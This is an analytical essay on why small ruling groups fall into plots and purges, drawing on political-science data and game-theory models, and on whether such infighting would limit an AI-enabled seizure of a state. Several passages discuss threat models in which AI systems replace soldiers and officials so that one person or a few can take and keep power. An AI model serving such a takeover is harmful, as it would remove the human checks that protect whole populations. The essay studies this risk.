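# Infighting in small ruling groups, and whether AI would end it

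## The argument and the terms it needs

Few dictators rule alone. Generals, party chiefs, relatives or business allies usually share the big decisions with the leader, or at least control enough soldiers, money or offices that the leader needs them. Political scientists study how these groups form, how they divide power, and why so many of their members turn on each other through plots, purges and succession fights. The subject now also matters to a debate about artificial intelligence, because some researchers worry that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize a state and hold it. A natural reply is that small groups that seize power tend to fight among themselves.

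In *Histories*, Herodotus attributes an early version of this argument to Darius, one of seven Persian nobles who had just killed a usurper and were debating what sort of government to set up. Darius says that in an oligarchy every man wants to be first, so the members come to hate each other, and hatred leads to faction, faction to killing, and killing back to monarchy. Darius wanted a monarchy and became the monarch, so he was not neutral. Aristotle, in *Politics*, thought democracy safer than oligarchy for a similar reason, which is that oligarchs can fall out with each other as well as with the people.

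### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. A few people cannot run a state by themselves, so each of them depends on partners.
2. Partners in power cannot bind one another, because no court or police force stands above them to make anyone keep a promise.
3. So they fight. One reaches for more than the agreed share, or another expects this and strikes first.
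4. The fighting leaves the group smaller or weaker, or brings it down.
5. A small group that took power with the help of AI would go the same way, and so would not rule for long.

The claims about dependence and missing enforcement are well supported. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that most dictators do not directly control enough resources to govern alone, and they express this as an inequality. Let λ be the share of all political power in the country that the ruler controls, and κ the share needed to stay in office. If λ is greater than κ, the ruler needs no allies. If λ is smaller, the ruler has to recruit allies who hold the difference, μ = κ − λ. For example, a ruler with 30% of the power, in a country where it takes 60% to stay in office, must find allies who hold another 30%.

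In return, those allies want revenue, appointments and policies they favour. The ruler can promise these things, but nobody can guarantee the promise. An authority strong enough to make the ruler keep it would also limit the powers that the ruler and the allies want to keep for themselves.

The lack of anyone to enforce bargains between rulers makes fighting possible, and maybe likely, but something more has to explain when it happens. People who cannot sue each other still keep plenty of bargains. Aristotle remarked that an oligarchy at unity with itself is hard to destroy from within, and gave the example of Pharsalus, where a few men governed a large population because they got on well. Boix and Svolik think that power-sharing can hold as long as the allies can credibly threaten to replace a ruler who cheats.

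Infighting may also shrink a ruling group without eliminating it, which is a problem for sceptics who hope that infighting will end the danger. Darius expected faction to end in one-man rule, and the economist Gordon Tullock later claimed that juntas shrink to one man. If they are right, infighting can leave a single ruler with no dangerous partners. Svolik notes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators who have eliminated the threat from their allies tend to stay in power for a long time. Fidel Castro, for example, ruled Cuba for half a century.

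People who worry about AI reply that it may remove the dependence on partners that the argument starts from. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues they could, λ might rise above κ for one person or a very small group, who would no longer need anyone who could betray them.

People who list reasons to doubt the danger do not always mention infighting. *Extreme power concentration*, a long article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses five objections to working on the problem, and none of them is that the people at the top would turn on each other.

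### The terms

The words in this debate slide around a good deal, so it helps to fix them. A restaurant will do for the everyday examples.

A *ruling group* is the few people who together hold decisive power in a state or organisation, such as three partners who own a restaurant and make all its decisions together. The phrase was the most common name for Stalin's inner circle. Svolik uses "ruling coalition" to mean the people who support a dictator and, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival.

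A *junta* is a ruling group of military officers. In the restaurant, the cooks, who have the knives, have taken over and run the place as a committee.

*Personal rule* is rule in which one person can dismiss or destroy every partner and no partner can do the same to that person. For example, one of the three restaurant owners would have personal rule if he quietly got control of the lease and the bank account and could then throw the other two out.

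A ruling general may be the head of a junta or a personal ruler. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, distinguish the two by whether other officers can limit the leader's actions. Drawing on Karen Remmer's work on Latin America, they point to practical signs, such as who controls the security services and who controls promotions. Officers who share power often insist that the general who becomes dictator retire from active duty, so that he cannot decide their careers. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty and controlled the army's promotions and retirements for 16 years. Within a few years, he had shaped a highly loyal force.

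Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" when allies can still check the leader by threatening to rebel, and "established" when they no longer can. A leader can move from the first to the second while in office. Stalin began as first among equals and ended with power over the fate of every Soviet official.

*Lieutenants* are the human subordinates (commanders, police chiefs, officials) whose work a ruler needs and who can therefore refuse or rebel. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered the security forces to disperse a crowd demanding his resignation. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was a prisoner.

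In the sceptical argument, "partners" means both lieutenants and fellow members of the ruling group. The distinction matters because even if AI did all the lieutenants' work, co-rulers would still have to deal with each other.

A *regime* is the people and rules that determine who may lead, and it can outlast any one leader. Similarly, when a family restaurant passes from mother to daughter, the family still decides who runs the kitchen.

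A *coup* is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove its leader by force or the threat of force, much as two of the restaurant's owners might change the locks while the third is on holiday. Researchers' definitions differ slightly. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a list of coups since 1950, count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the executive, successful or not. Svolik applies the word to forced removals by any insider, with or without soldiers, so he includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

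A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because no one can make a party keep its promise once it would gain by breaking it. For example, one restaurant partner might work all summer in exchange for the winter takings, but in December the other partner controls the till and could keep the money. The first partner could at least go to court, but rulers have no court above them, and in Svolik's account violence ultimately settles their disputes.

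### What "short-lived" can mean

A sceptic who says that a small group would not rule for long could mean that the group would lose members, that its leader would lose power, or that the regime would end. Aristotle drew part of this distinction when he wrote that some revolutions change the constitution, while in others people leave the form of government alone and try to take control of the administration.

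An invented case shows how much these outcomes can differ. Five colonels seize a country. They agree that a council of senior officers will choose the president from its own members, and that nobody outside the army will have a say. In the second year, the president has one of the colonels shot for plotting. In the fourth year, the other three, afraid that they are next, force the president into exile and make one of themselves president. Younger officers fill the empty seats. Twenty years after the coup, all five founders are dead, abroad or retired, but a council of senior officers still chooses the president.

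The founding group started losing members after two years, and its leader fell after four. The regime is still in power after twenty years, and people outside the army have as little say as at the start. Anyone who judged the regime by how long its members or leader lasted would wrongly classify it as a short-lived junta.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz draw much the same distinction in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, using data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. When a coup replaces one military leader with another from the same inner circle, they record a change of leader. They record the end of a regime only if the leadership group changes too, for instance from officers of one ethnic group to officers of another. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a fellow officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the regime continued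 under the same basic rules.

This was not unusual. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime. Geddes and colleagues estimate that using the fall of leaders to measure the survival of regimes underestimates the durability of autocracy by about half. The gap between how long leaders and regimes last is smallest in dictatorships built around one man, where the two usually fall together. More than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy.

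A long list of murdered colonels and deposed presidents supports the view that belonging to a ruling group is dangerous. It gives much weaker support to the view that rule by such groups is brief, which is the view the argument about AI depends on.

### Seizing power and keeping it

People can conclude from the sceptical argument either that a small group could not seize power or that it could not keep it. Infighting bears mainly on whether the group could keep power.

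Seizing power requires the plotters to cooperate for days or weeks. During that time they have a common enemy, they can all expect punishment if they fail, and they do not yet have much to divide. They quarrel over their shares later, when one controls the army, another controls the treasury, and each can see how the other might use that control. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days, so a coup still counts as successful if the group starts arresting its own members two weeks after taking the capital.

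Soldiers are the clearest example. Since the Second World War, officers have overthrown many civilian governments. But Geddes and colleagues report that regimes in which officers rule jointly don't last as long as democracies or other autocracies. So a group that struggles to hold power together isn't necessarily bad at taking it.

Infighting could still prevent a seizure of power if the plotters expect it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an officer gives a plot an even chance of success. If he trusts his partners and puts his chance of surviving the infighting afterwards at 90%, his chance of ending up securely in power is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If he trusts them less and puts his chance of surviving at 40%, his chance of ending up securely in power drops to 20%, and staying out starts to look sensible. The plot is equally likely to succeed in both cases, but in the second, the commitment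 problem he expects after the seizure discourages him from joining.

There is some indirect evidence for this kind of caution. Officers value the unity of the armed forces, and according to Geddes and colleagues, this can deter a coup when the plotters fear it would divide the army. But a split in the army is not quite the same as betrayal by an ally two years later, and the finding shows only that plotters think about divisions on their own side before they act.

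Fear of betrayal may not be a reliable deterrent. It weighs most on the partners who expect to lose, and may not trouble the one who expects to do the betraying. Fear can also encourage a power grab. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone believes that everyone else is consolidating power, some people may try to seize it first. Whatever deterrent exists has not stopped people from attempting coups. Powell and Thyne's list includes an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

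With AI the deterrent might be even weaker, because it works only on people who need each other. 80,000 Hours thinks it could become possible for a small group to take over a government using AI workforces and no human help. Two or three people who did this would still have to worry about each other, but someone who did it alone would have no partner to fear before or after the seizure.

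## How long small ruling groups last and who removes their leaders

When dictators lose power by force, they usually lose it to people on their own side. Svolik examined the authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008, and found 316 who left by what he calls nonconstitutional means. This excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, so most of these leaders left office against their will. The records are unclear about how 13 of them left. The other 303 divide as follows.

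| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed twice as many leaders as all other causes combined. Removal by insiders is still the most common cause if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year.

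The 68% is a share of forced exits only, and many dictators die of natural causes or hand over power on schedule. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis on coups, cites research by Frantz and Stein on all the ways autocratic leaders leave office. In that research, coups account for nearly a third of all exits and regular transitions for just over a fifth.

Svolik also defines "insider" broadly, as anyone from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. That covers both Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership and the officers who overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. Khrushchev's fall is a clear case of a ruling group turning on its leader, while Nkrumah's looks more like a rebellion by subordinates. The figure of 205 includes both kinds of removal, so it doesn't show how often co-rulers betray each other. This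 is a serious gap for the argument about AI, because AI might replace officers like those who overthrew Nkrumah but not co-rulers like Khrushchev's colleagues.

### How long leaders last

McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, calculates from Svolik's data that the median dictator served three and a half years. The mean is higher, at 7.2 years, because a few rulers like Castro and Muammar Qaddafi stayed for four or five decades. Only about one in ten lasted 20 years or more. Many fell within a year, and excluding them raises the median to six years.

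The danger from insiders also seems to fade the longer a leader stays in power. Coups account for 78% of exits among leaders who lost power after one to five years, 74% after six to ten years, 52% after 11 to 15 years, and 12% after 25 to 30 years. For most leaders in the last group, illness or old age was a greater threat than their colleagues.

Svolik's explanation is that rulers who survive the early years use them to weaken their allies. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody's position changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 rulers start with a loyal army and a 5% yearly risk of being overthrown, and another 50 start with a hostile army and a 40% risk. In the first year the average risk is 22.5%. By the sixth year nearly all the weak rulers have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 8%, although no ruler has become any safer. McGovern makes the related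 objection that Svolik uses time in office as a stand-in for a ruler's power over his allies, which makes the explanation of long tenure close to circular.

### How long regimes last

In Geddes and colleagues' data, the median autocratic regime survives 14 years. The average time before someone ousts a leader is about seven years.

These averages combine types of regime that differ greatly. Geddes and colleagues sort autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. A ruling party controls them in a dominant-party regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a group of officers who can restrain each other in a military regime. In a personalist regime, one man controls them, whether or not he is a military officer. The classification also includes hybrids and a couple of rarer types.

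Military regimes lose their leaders most often. Excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, they lose a leader in roughly 16 to 20% of years, depending on the list of leaders used, and the regime itself ends in about 13% of years. For monarchies, the figures are about 5% and 2%. Dominant-party regimes resemble monarchies but lose their leaders slightly more often. Personalist regimes usually fall with their leader, though the Duvalier regime in Haiti survived when a son succeeded his father.

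If the yearly risk of falling stayed constant at 13%, the average military regime would last 1/0.13 years, or a little under eight. At 2%, the average monarchy would last 50. These are rough estimates, especially the one for monarchies, because real risks are not constant and very few monarchies have fallen since 1946. Geddes and colleagues report a median life of eight years for military and personalist regimes together. They find that dominant-party regimes and monarchies together last about as long as a typical unbroken stretch of undemocratic government, which is 23 years in one widely used data set.

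Older data, sorted differently, give a similar ranking. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), an exploratory blog post, uses records going back to 1800 to estimate how long it takes for half the regimes of each kind to disappear. Hereditary monarchies take nearly 32 years. For systems in which a narrow elite picks the leader, such as communist one-party states, the figure is close to that for democracies, about 17 years.

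The sceptic is right that rule by military officers tends to be brief compared with other autocracies. It is less clear that eight years is brief by other standards, since two full terms of an American president last just as long.

### Where the juntas are

The term "military dictatorship" can cover very different sets of cases. In a rival data set, José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland call a dictatorship military if its leader ever served in the armed forces, not counting service in the Second World War. They find 1,737 country-years (one country in one year) of military rule between 1946 and 2008, while Geddes and colleagues find 575. Much of the difference comes from strongmen such as Idi Amin of Uganda. Amin was a general, but he had many other officers murdered and rarely needed to bargain with the rest, so Geddes and colleagues count his regime as personalist. The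 ruler had a military background in a little over half of their personalist country-years.

True juntas therefore belong to the smaller set, along with larger councils of officers. Brazil from 1964 to 1985 is a good example. Most of the officer corps supported the original coup, and officers consulted one another about each planned change of president. Geddes and colleagues regard officers' ability to enforce term limits and manage successions as the strongest sign that a dictator answers to them.

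Bolivia shows how much the measured length of junta rule depends on how regimes are classified. Men with a military past governed the country from 1964 to 1979. Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in that period, though it could be seen as one. General René Barrientos ruled with one faction of the army and a set of civilian allies until he died in 1969. General Alfredo Ovando then seized power and set up a junta of top officers. In 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer seized power and established a regime under his personal control. By this count, a junta governed for two of the 15 years.

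A regime that short wouldn't have appeared in the data Geddes used for a 1999 article, which left out monarchies and any regime that lasted less than three years. The newer data include short regimes. Leaving out the quickest collapses makes ruling groups look more durable than they are, which matters when comparing studies from before and after the change.

A subtler problem is that researchers classify a regime after seeing how it behaved. Geddes and colleagues point out that strongmen usually emerge after a seizure of power. Leadership in the first months tends to be shared and rather chaotic, and then one officer may push the others aside. In hindsight, researchers may well label such a regime personalist. The military category would then include the groups that went on sharing power but leave out some in which one member beat the rest. The label also depends partly on whether the dictator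 has had other officers killed or jailed, so it would be circular to use it to show that some types of regime have more infighting than others. The 13% failure rate describes officers who continued to restrain each other, rather than all groups of officers that seized power together.

### Coups, and the rulers they install

Coup attempts fail about as often as they succeed. Powell and Thyne's original dataset lists 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

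Ten countries account for more than a third of all coups since 1950, so the 457 cases are not separate tests of what happens when insiders fall out. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings led a coup in 1979, after which eight people were executed, three of them former heads of state. He led another in 1981 and then suppressed three further attempts against himself. A few such countries can shape a worldwide average, and whatever made Ghana unstable in those years was present in every one of its coups.

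Leaders already in office can take more power by staying when the rules say they should go. Zhu calls this an "autocoup" and lists 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. It is easier than a coup because the incumbent already commands the government and can often make the move look legal, for instance with a referendum that abolishes term limits. Coup plotters have to organise in secret and hope that the rest of the army goes along.

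At first sight, rulers who extend their own power last longer than rulers who arrive by coup. Zhu finds that self-extenders lasted an average of 9.4 years, counted from the date when their legitimate term would have run out, while leaders installed by a coup lasted an average of 6.6 years. In one version of the analysis, 75 of 152 coup-installed leaders were eventually forced out, compared with 20 of 58 self-extenders.

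The gap mostly disappears when Zhu takes other conditions into account. Zhu estimates hazard ratios, which compare the risk that two kinds of leader face at any given moment, so a ratio of 2 means twice the risk. Both groups are compared with leaders who came to office by regular means. A model that uses only the conditions when a leader took office gives coup-installed leaders a ratio of 1.77. A fuller model, which tracks yearly changes in the economy and political violence, gives them 1.26 and the self-extenders 1.22, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from 1. The type of regime matters much more. Compared with leaders of dominant-party regimes, leaders of military regimes face 3.17 times the risk of removal, and personalist leaders 1.78 times.

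Zhu concludes that how a leader took power has no independent effect on how long he lasts. I would not call the question closed, however, because the coup often determines the type of regime.

Officers who seize power tend to found military regimes. If those regimes fall quickly, controlling for regime type hides part of the coup's effect. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 10% less risk than a regular leader faces to about 75% more.

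Zhu also leaves out every leader who lasted less than 180 days, on the grounds that many of them never consolidated power. That is reasonable for a study of established rulers, but it removes some of the most relevant cases for a study of infighting, such as a leader ousted by a partner in the second month, which is what the sceptical argument predicts.

### What the counts can and cannot bear

None of these data sets records how many people were in the ruling group, so they can't be used to compare how long groups of three and groups of 30 last. Geddes and colleagues deliberately classify regimes by whose interests the leadership represents, not by its size. The closest category is the junta, but a junta usually represents an officer corps that commands thousands of armed men, any of whom might have different aims.

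Even an accurate count of a ruling group's members would be hard to interpret, because rulers choose the group's size with their own safety in mind. Geddes and colleagues explain that in a disciplined army, a few senior officers can make a bargain and expect their subordinates to respect it. In an army split by ethnic or personal rivalries, they can't expect this, so leaders may set up a larger ruling committee to give more officers a stake. If small juntas turned out to last longer than big ones, the reason might be that small juntas form in armies that were already united.

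Some juntas also end because their members want to give up power. Force brought down only about 43% of the military regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010, compared with 64% of dominant-party regimes and more than 90% of personalist ones. Officers usually give up power by holding an election among civilian candidates, and they rarely run themselves. Some coups against military rulers also aim to return power to civilians. Duration alone therefore doesn't show whether a junta that lasted six years handed over power as it had always planned or collapsed from infighting.

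Splits among the officers are still one of the main reasons juntas decide to give up power, since many officers care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government. But officers can return to the army, while 69% of personalist rulers face exile, prison or death after they fall, which helps explain why so few negotiate their way out. A small group that had seized a state with AI might be closer to the position of a personalist ruler than to that of a general with a career and a pension. If so, it would take longer to give up power than juntas do.

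Poverty and conflict could cause both a junta's rise and its collapse. Zhu finds that leaders of richer countries are less likely to lose office by force and that political violence raises the risk. Military regimes remain much more dangerous for their leaders after Zhu adjusts for income, growth, violence and population, so these conditions probably don't explain the whole difference. But Zhu doesn't adjust for how divided the army was before the coup, and those divisions could easily cause both the coup and the infighting that follows.

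Evidence that ruling groups can make themselves last needs the same care. About 60% of dictators who seized power by armed force later created a civilian party or allied themselves with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party survived on average three times as long as those without one. A party may well help by giving the leader supporters outside the military. But a junta that collapses in its first year has little time to found a party, so some of that gap would appear even if parties had no effect on survival.

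## Why partners in power cannot trust each other

Counts of fallen leaders show that insiders are dangerous. People who gain so much by ruling together keep wrecking the arrangement partly because no court can enforce their bargains, and they need not be unusually greedy or irrational to do so. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews models in which autocrats have the same goals as elected politicians, such as staying in office, making money or advancing a political cause, but face fewer limits on how they pursue them.

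### Taking a little more than agreed

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) gives the best-known account of how a power-sharing deal breaks down. A dictator and his allies start with a bargain about who controls what. The dictator's position gives him chances to take slightly more than his share, for instance by putting a loyal colonel in charge of the capital's garrison. The allies see only part of what he does, so they can't be sure whether the appointment is routine or the start of a power grab. Their only real way to punish cheating is a coup, and they could lose everything if it fails, so they tend to let doubtful cases pass. Eventually, either they rebel and he falls, or he becomes too strong for them to remove.

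Small thefts can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the allies' share of power is worth 50 to them. A coup has a 60% chance of success, which would leave them with 70, and failure would leave them with nothing. On average the coup is worth 0.6 × 70, or 42, so if the dictator cuts their share to 45, they do better to accept it. But he uses what he took to strengthen his control of the army, and the chance of a successful coup drops to 50%. A coup is now worth only 35, so he can cut their share to 40. By the time the chance is down to 20%, a coup is worth 14, and he can take most of what they had.

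Allies who could foresee the whole sequence would rebel at the start, since a gamble worth 42 is better than ending up with 14. A dictator who knew this would keep to the bargain. But the allies can't see clearly what the dictator is doing, so they may tolerate a real power grab or rebel against a dictator who was keeping his word.

Svolik calls a dictator's rule contested while his allies can credibly threaten a coup, and established once they no longer can. Stalin's rule gradually changed from contested to established. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides Soviet supreme power into periods of oligarchy and dictatorship and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. Stalin's successors did not inherit his complete dominance over his colleagues.

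If this account is right, a leader's risk of removal should be high at first and fall as he gains power. Suppose that 100 leaders each face a 40% risk of a successful coup in the first year, 30% in the second, 20% in the third, 10% in the fourth and none after that. About 70 of them fall within four years, and the other 30 rule until illness or old age. So leaders who start in identical positions can have very different careers. Coups do account for a smaller share of exits as tenure grows, though that would also happen if the weakest rulers fell first.

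Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that dictators often move against their partners openly, so secrecy can't explain why the partners put up with it. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting.

A ruler who moves against a rival may be overthrown by him, because the rival doesn't lose his allies immediately and now has a strong reason to use them. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours they had taken the main state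 buildings and arrested Sharif. Sharif was elected, but dictators can make the same mistake.

Sudduth argues that dictators purge their partners when those partners are temporarily weak. Suppose the partners have a 20% chance of a successful coup this year and expect it to recover to 40% next year. The dictator can purge enough of them to keep next year's chance at 20%. The partners would then gain nothing by rebelling now instead of waiting, so they tolerate the purge even though they can see what he is doing. If their chance were 40% in both years, any purge would make waiting worse than rebelling, and they would rebel at once.

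Sudduth accepts that secrecy matters in some cases, so both explanations can be right. In both, the dictator can't credibly promise to stop, but they differ about when his partners are most exposed. Sudduth expects a new ruler to have his best opportunity just after a coup, when few officers are willing to attempt another, and he can use it against the people who put him in power.

### Striking first

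Partners may also fight when neither has cheated, because each fears what the other will do. A simple model from game theory makes this reasoning precise.

Two generals share power. If both hold back, each gets 50. If they fight, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but fighting reduces each general's payoff by *c*. A general who strikes by surprise wins with probability *p*. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 − *c*. One general's expected payoffs are as follows.

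| | The partner holds back | The partner strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | 100(1 − *p*) − *c* |
| **Strike** | 100*p* − *c* | 50 − *c* |

Let *q* be the chance, in this general's mind, that the partner is about to strike. Weighting each column by its probability and subtracting the bottom row from the top leaves 50 − 100*p* + *c*(1 − *q*). Holding back is better as long as that number is positive, which means as long as

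*q* < 1 − (100*p* − 50)/*c*.

The right-hand side is the amount of suspicion the partnership can survive. Three sets of values give very different answers.

| *p* | *c* | Strike a partner who holds back | Hold back and suffer a strike | Both strike | When to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | If the feared chance of a strike is under 50% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Only with complete trust |
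| 0.9 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 45 | Never |

With *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, neither general wants to attack a partner he trusts, because striking yields 40 and sharing yields 50. But if he thinks his partner is more likely than not to attack, he should strike first. Peace and war are therefore both stable, and which one the generals get depends on what they believe about each other. Even a general with no ambition may strike because he thinks his partner is afraid of him and might attack.

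When *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7, striking a trusting partner becomes exactly as good as sharing, so the slightest suspicion makes striking the better choice. This modest increase in the advantage of surprise cuts the tolerable level of suspicion from one half to zero.

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, each partner does better by striking, whether or not they trust the other. Striking yields 85 instead of 50 if the other holds back, and 45 instead of 5 if the other strikes. So both strike and expect 45 each, although sharing would have given them 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

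The losses from a fight deter a general only to the extent that he thinks peace is possible, because if he expects an attack, he expects to suffer them whatever he does. The partners can't easily reassure each other, since someone planning an attack would offer the same assurances as someone who wasn't. People in ordinary life often keep bargains because they will meet again and a cheated partner can retaliate, but a general who kills his partner has no retaliation from him to fear.

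Gehlbach and Svolik's review describes a harsher model, in which the stronger member of a pair can always eliminate the weaker without losing anything, so only a pair with exactly equal power can last. Real fights are riskier, and a third partner can affect whether attacking makes sense, because the weaker members may have reason to protect each other.

### Why coups turn on what officers expect

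The general in this game makes one decision and his forces follow. Sudduth's model likewise treats the dictator's partners as a single player. In a real coup, dozens of officers decide separately, and each has to guess what the others will do.

Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book, contrasts this with the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and joining the losing side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to convince them that almost the whole military is already on board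 and that any resistance is minor. One way to do this is to seize the main radio station and broadcast the claim. If enough officers believe it, they go along with the coup, which then has the support the plotters claimed.

Singh finds a strong correlation between plotters' success and their ability to project control by broadcasting. The correlation probably overstates the effect of a broadcast, because plotters who are already winning can seize the radio station more easily. Still, if only firepower counted, it would be hard to explain why plotters go to such trouble to seize one.

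*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) puts the same idea into equations. An officer who joins a successful coup gains *b*, and one who joins a failed coup loses *k*. Joining makes sense only if the chance of success is above *k*/(*b* + *k*). If *b* is 20 and *k* is 60, an officer needs to be more than 75% sure the coup will succeed. It succeeds if the share of officers who join is at least as large as the regime's strength, θ, so when θ = 0.4, at least 40% must join. Even if every officer wants the ruler gone, each may stay in the barracks because he expects the others to.

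In the model, each officer gets a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is. When those impressions are very accurate, an officer who is exactly undecided thinks every share of officers joining, from none to all, is equally likely. He therefore sees a 60% chance that at least 40% will join, which is less than the 75% chance he needs, so he stays out. The coup works only if a quarter of the officers or fewer would be enough, or in general if θ is no greater than *b*/(*b* + *k*). A ruler whom most of his officers would like to remove can survive because they doubt each other. Real officers may not reason this neatly. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to this way of predicting which outcome people settle on.

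Plotters have to keep a coup secret from almost everyone until the day it happens, when everyone has to know about it and know that everyone else knows. If each officer they approach has a 5% chance of informing on them (an invented figure), they have a 60% chance of staying secret after approaching ten people, but only a 21% chance after approaching thirty. A plot large enough to reassure its members is therefore likely to leak, so plotters who want to stay secret have to act before they know who will follow them. Secrecy also harms partners who aren't plotting, because their loyal behaviour proves very little when a careful conspirator would behave the same way.

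Rulers can also manipulate expectations. Sudduth cites the political scientist Philip Roessler's argument that a public purge marks the victim as "the losing horse" and scares off potential backers. Timoneda (2020), in *Institutions as Signals*, argues that weak dictators bring more people into the ruling coalition and create visible institutions to advertise their support. A would-be plotter then has less relative power and more reason to doubt that others would join. Councils and parties may also help partners keep their bargains.

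### The Argentine junta, 1976 to 1983

Argentina's last military rulers tried to solve the problem of trust before they took power. In late 1975, the heads of the army, navy and air force, General Jorge Videla, Admiral Emilio Massera and Brigadier Orlando Agosti, began planning the coup they carried out on March 24, 1976. The reporter Gugliotta (1986), in *The Inner Workings of Dictatorship*, reconstructed what followed from internal documents and officials who had become willing to talk. He quotes advisers to Videla and to Videla's chief of staff, Roberto Viola, so his portraits of their rivals may be somewhat unkind.

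The commanders divided jobs and authority into thirds to limit rivalry between the services and stop any officer from becoming a popular strongman. The three would hold supreme power together and appoint a president, whom they called the "Fourth Man", with only the powers they gave him.

Before they had even begun, they made an exception for Videla, who became president while remaining army chief and a member of the junta. He and Viola argued that the early years needed a firmer hand, and the navy agreed on condition that the arrangement was temporary. The services divided offices equally but never had equal force, since four army corps commanders led the vast majority of the country's armed men. Aguila, in the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*, describes the result as collective rule in which the army came first, unlike in Chile, where Pinochet made power personal.

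Massera openly wanted to be president. The admiral who ran the foreign ministry couldn't stop Videla from choosing his own ambassadors to important countries, so the navy snubbed them and made policy without them. The commanders themselves fought mostly through appointments and vetoes, but people below them were in more danger. Videla's ambassador to Venezuela, Héctor Hidalgo Solá, disappeared in 1977 during one such dispute. Elena Holmberg, a former cultural attaché in Paris, came into conflict with the navy and was murdered in 1978.

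Videla's period as an exception ended in 1978. Choosing a president required a unanimous vote, but the navy would accept "anyone but Videla" and the army would accept only him. The commanders passed the decision to a meeting of 22 senior officers, who argued fiercely, adjourned, met again and kept Videla as president until March 1981 despite the navy's veto.

Viola's fall comes closest to the slow loss of power in Svolik's model. He retired from the army at the end of 1979 to prepare for the presidency and left its command to Leopoldo Galtieri, who had always supported him. Galtieri soon began pushing Viola's favourite generals into retirement and putting his own followers in key posts, and he forbade Viola to lobby serving generals. None of this was secret, but Viola could not stop it without the command he had given up.

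The junta still elected Viola in October 1980, by two votes to one after another deadlock, and he took office the following March. On November 9, 1981, the government announced that Viola had had a medical examination, and rumours of a coup spread immediately. Galtieri consulted the junta and his major generals, who all approved. Because he could ask them first, he hardly had to guess what they would do. On December 11, the junta dismissed Viola and gave Galtieri the rest of his term.

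The power grab was the reverse of the one Svolik describes. The president was the weak partner, and the threat came from the man who controlled army promotions. So the person with the title of dictator isn't always the one the others should fear.

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands a little over three months after Viola's dismissal and lost the war. The regime had four juntas, by Aguila's count. Infighting clearly shortened Viola's presidency, but the regime itself lasted seven and a half years, about average for military rule, and collapsed only after the defeat.

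### Ideology, friendship and shared guilt

Some promises did hold in Argentina. Videla gave up the army command in 1978, and Massera retired a month later, although he still wanted the presidency. One possible reason, which Geddes gives in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009), is that commanders of a professional military can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power and credibly threaten to remove one who doesn't. An officer corps with established habits of promotion and retirement can therefore enforce some bargains without a court. But Galtieri used his powers over promotion and retirement to isolate Viola.

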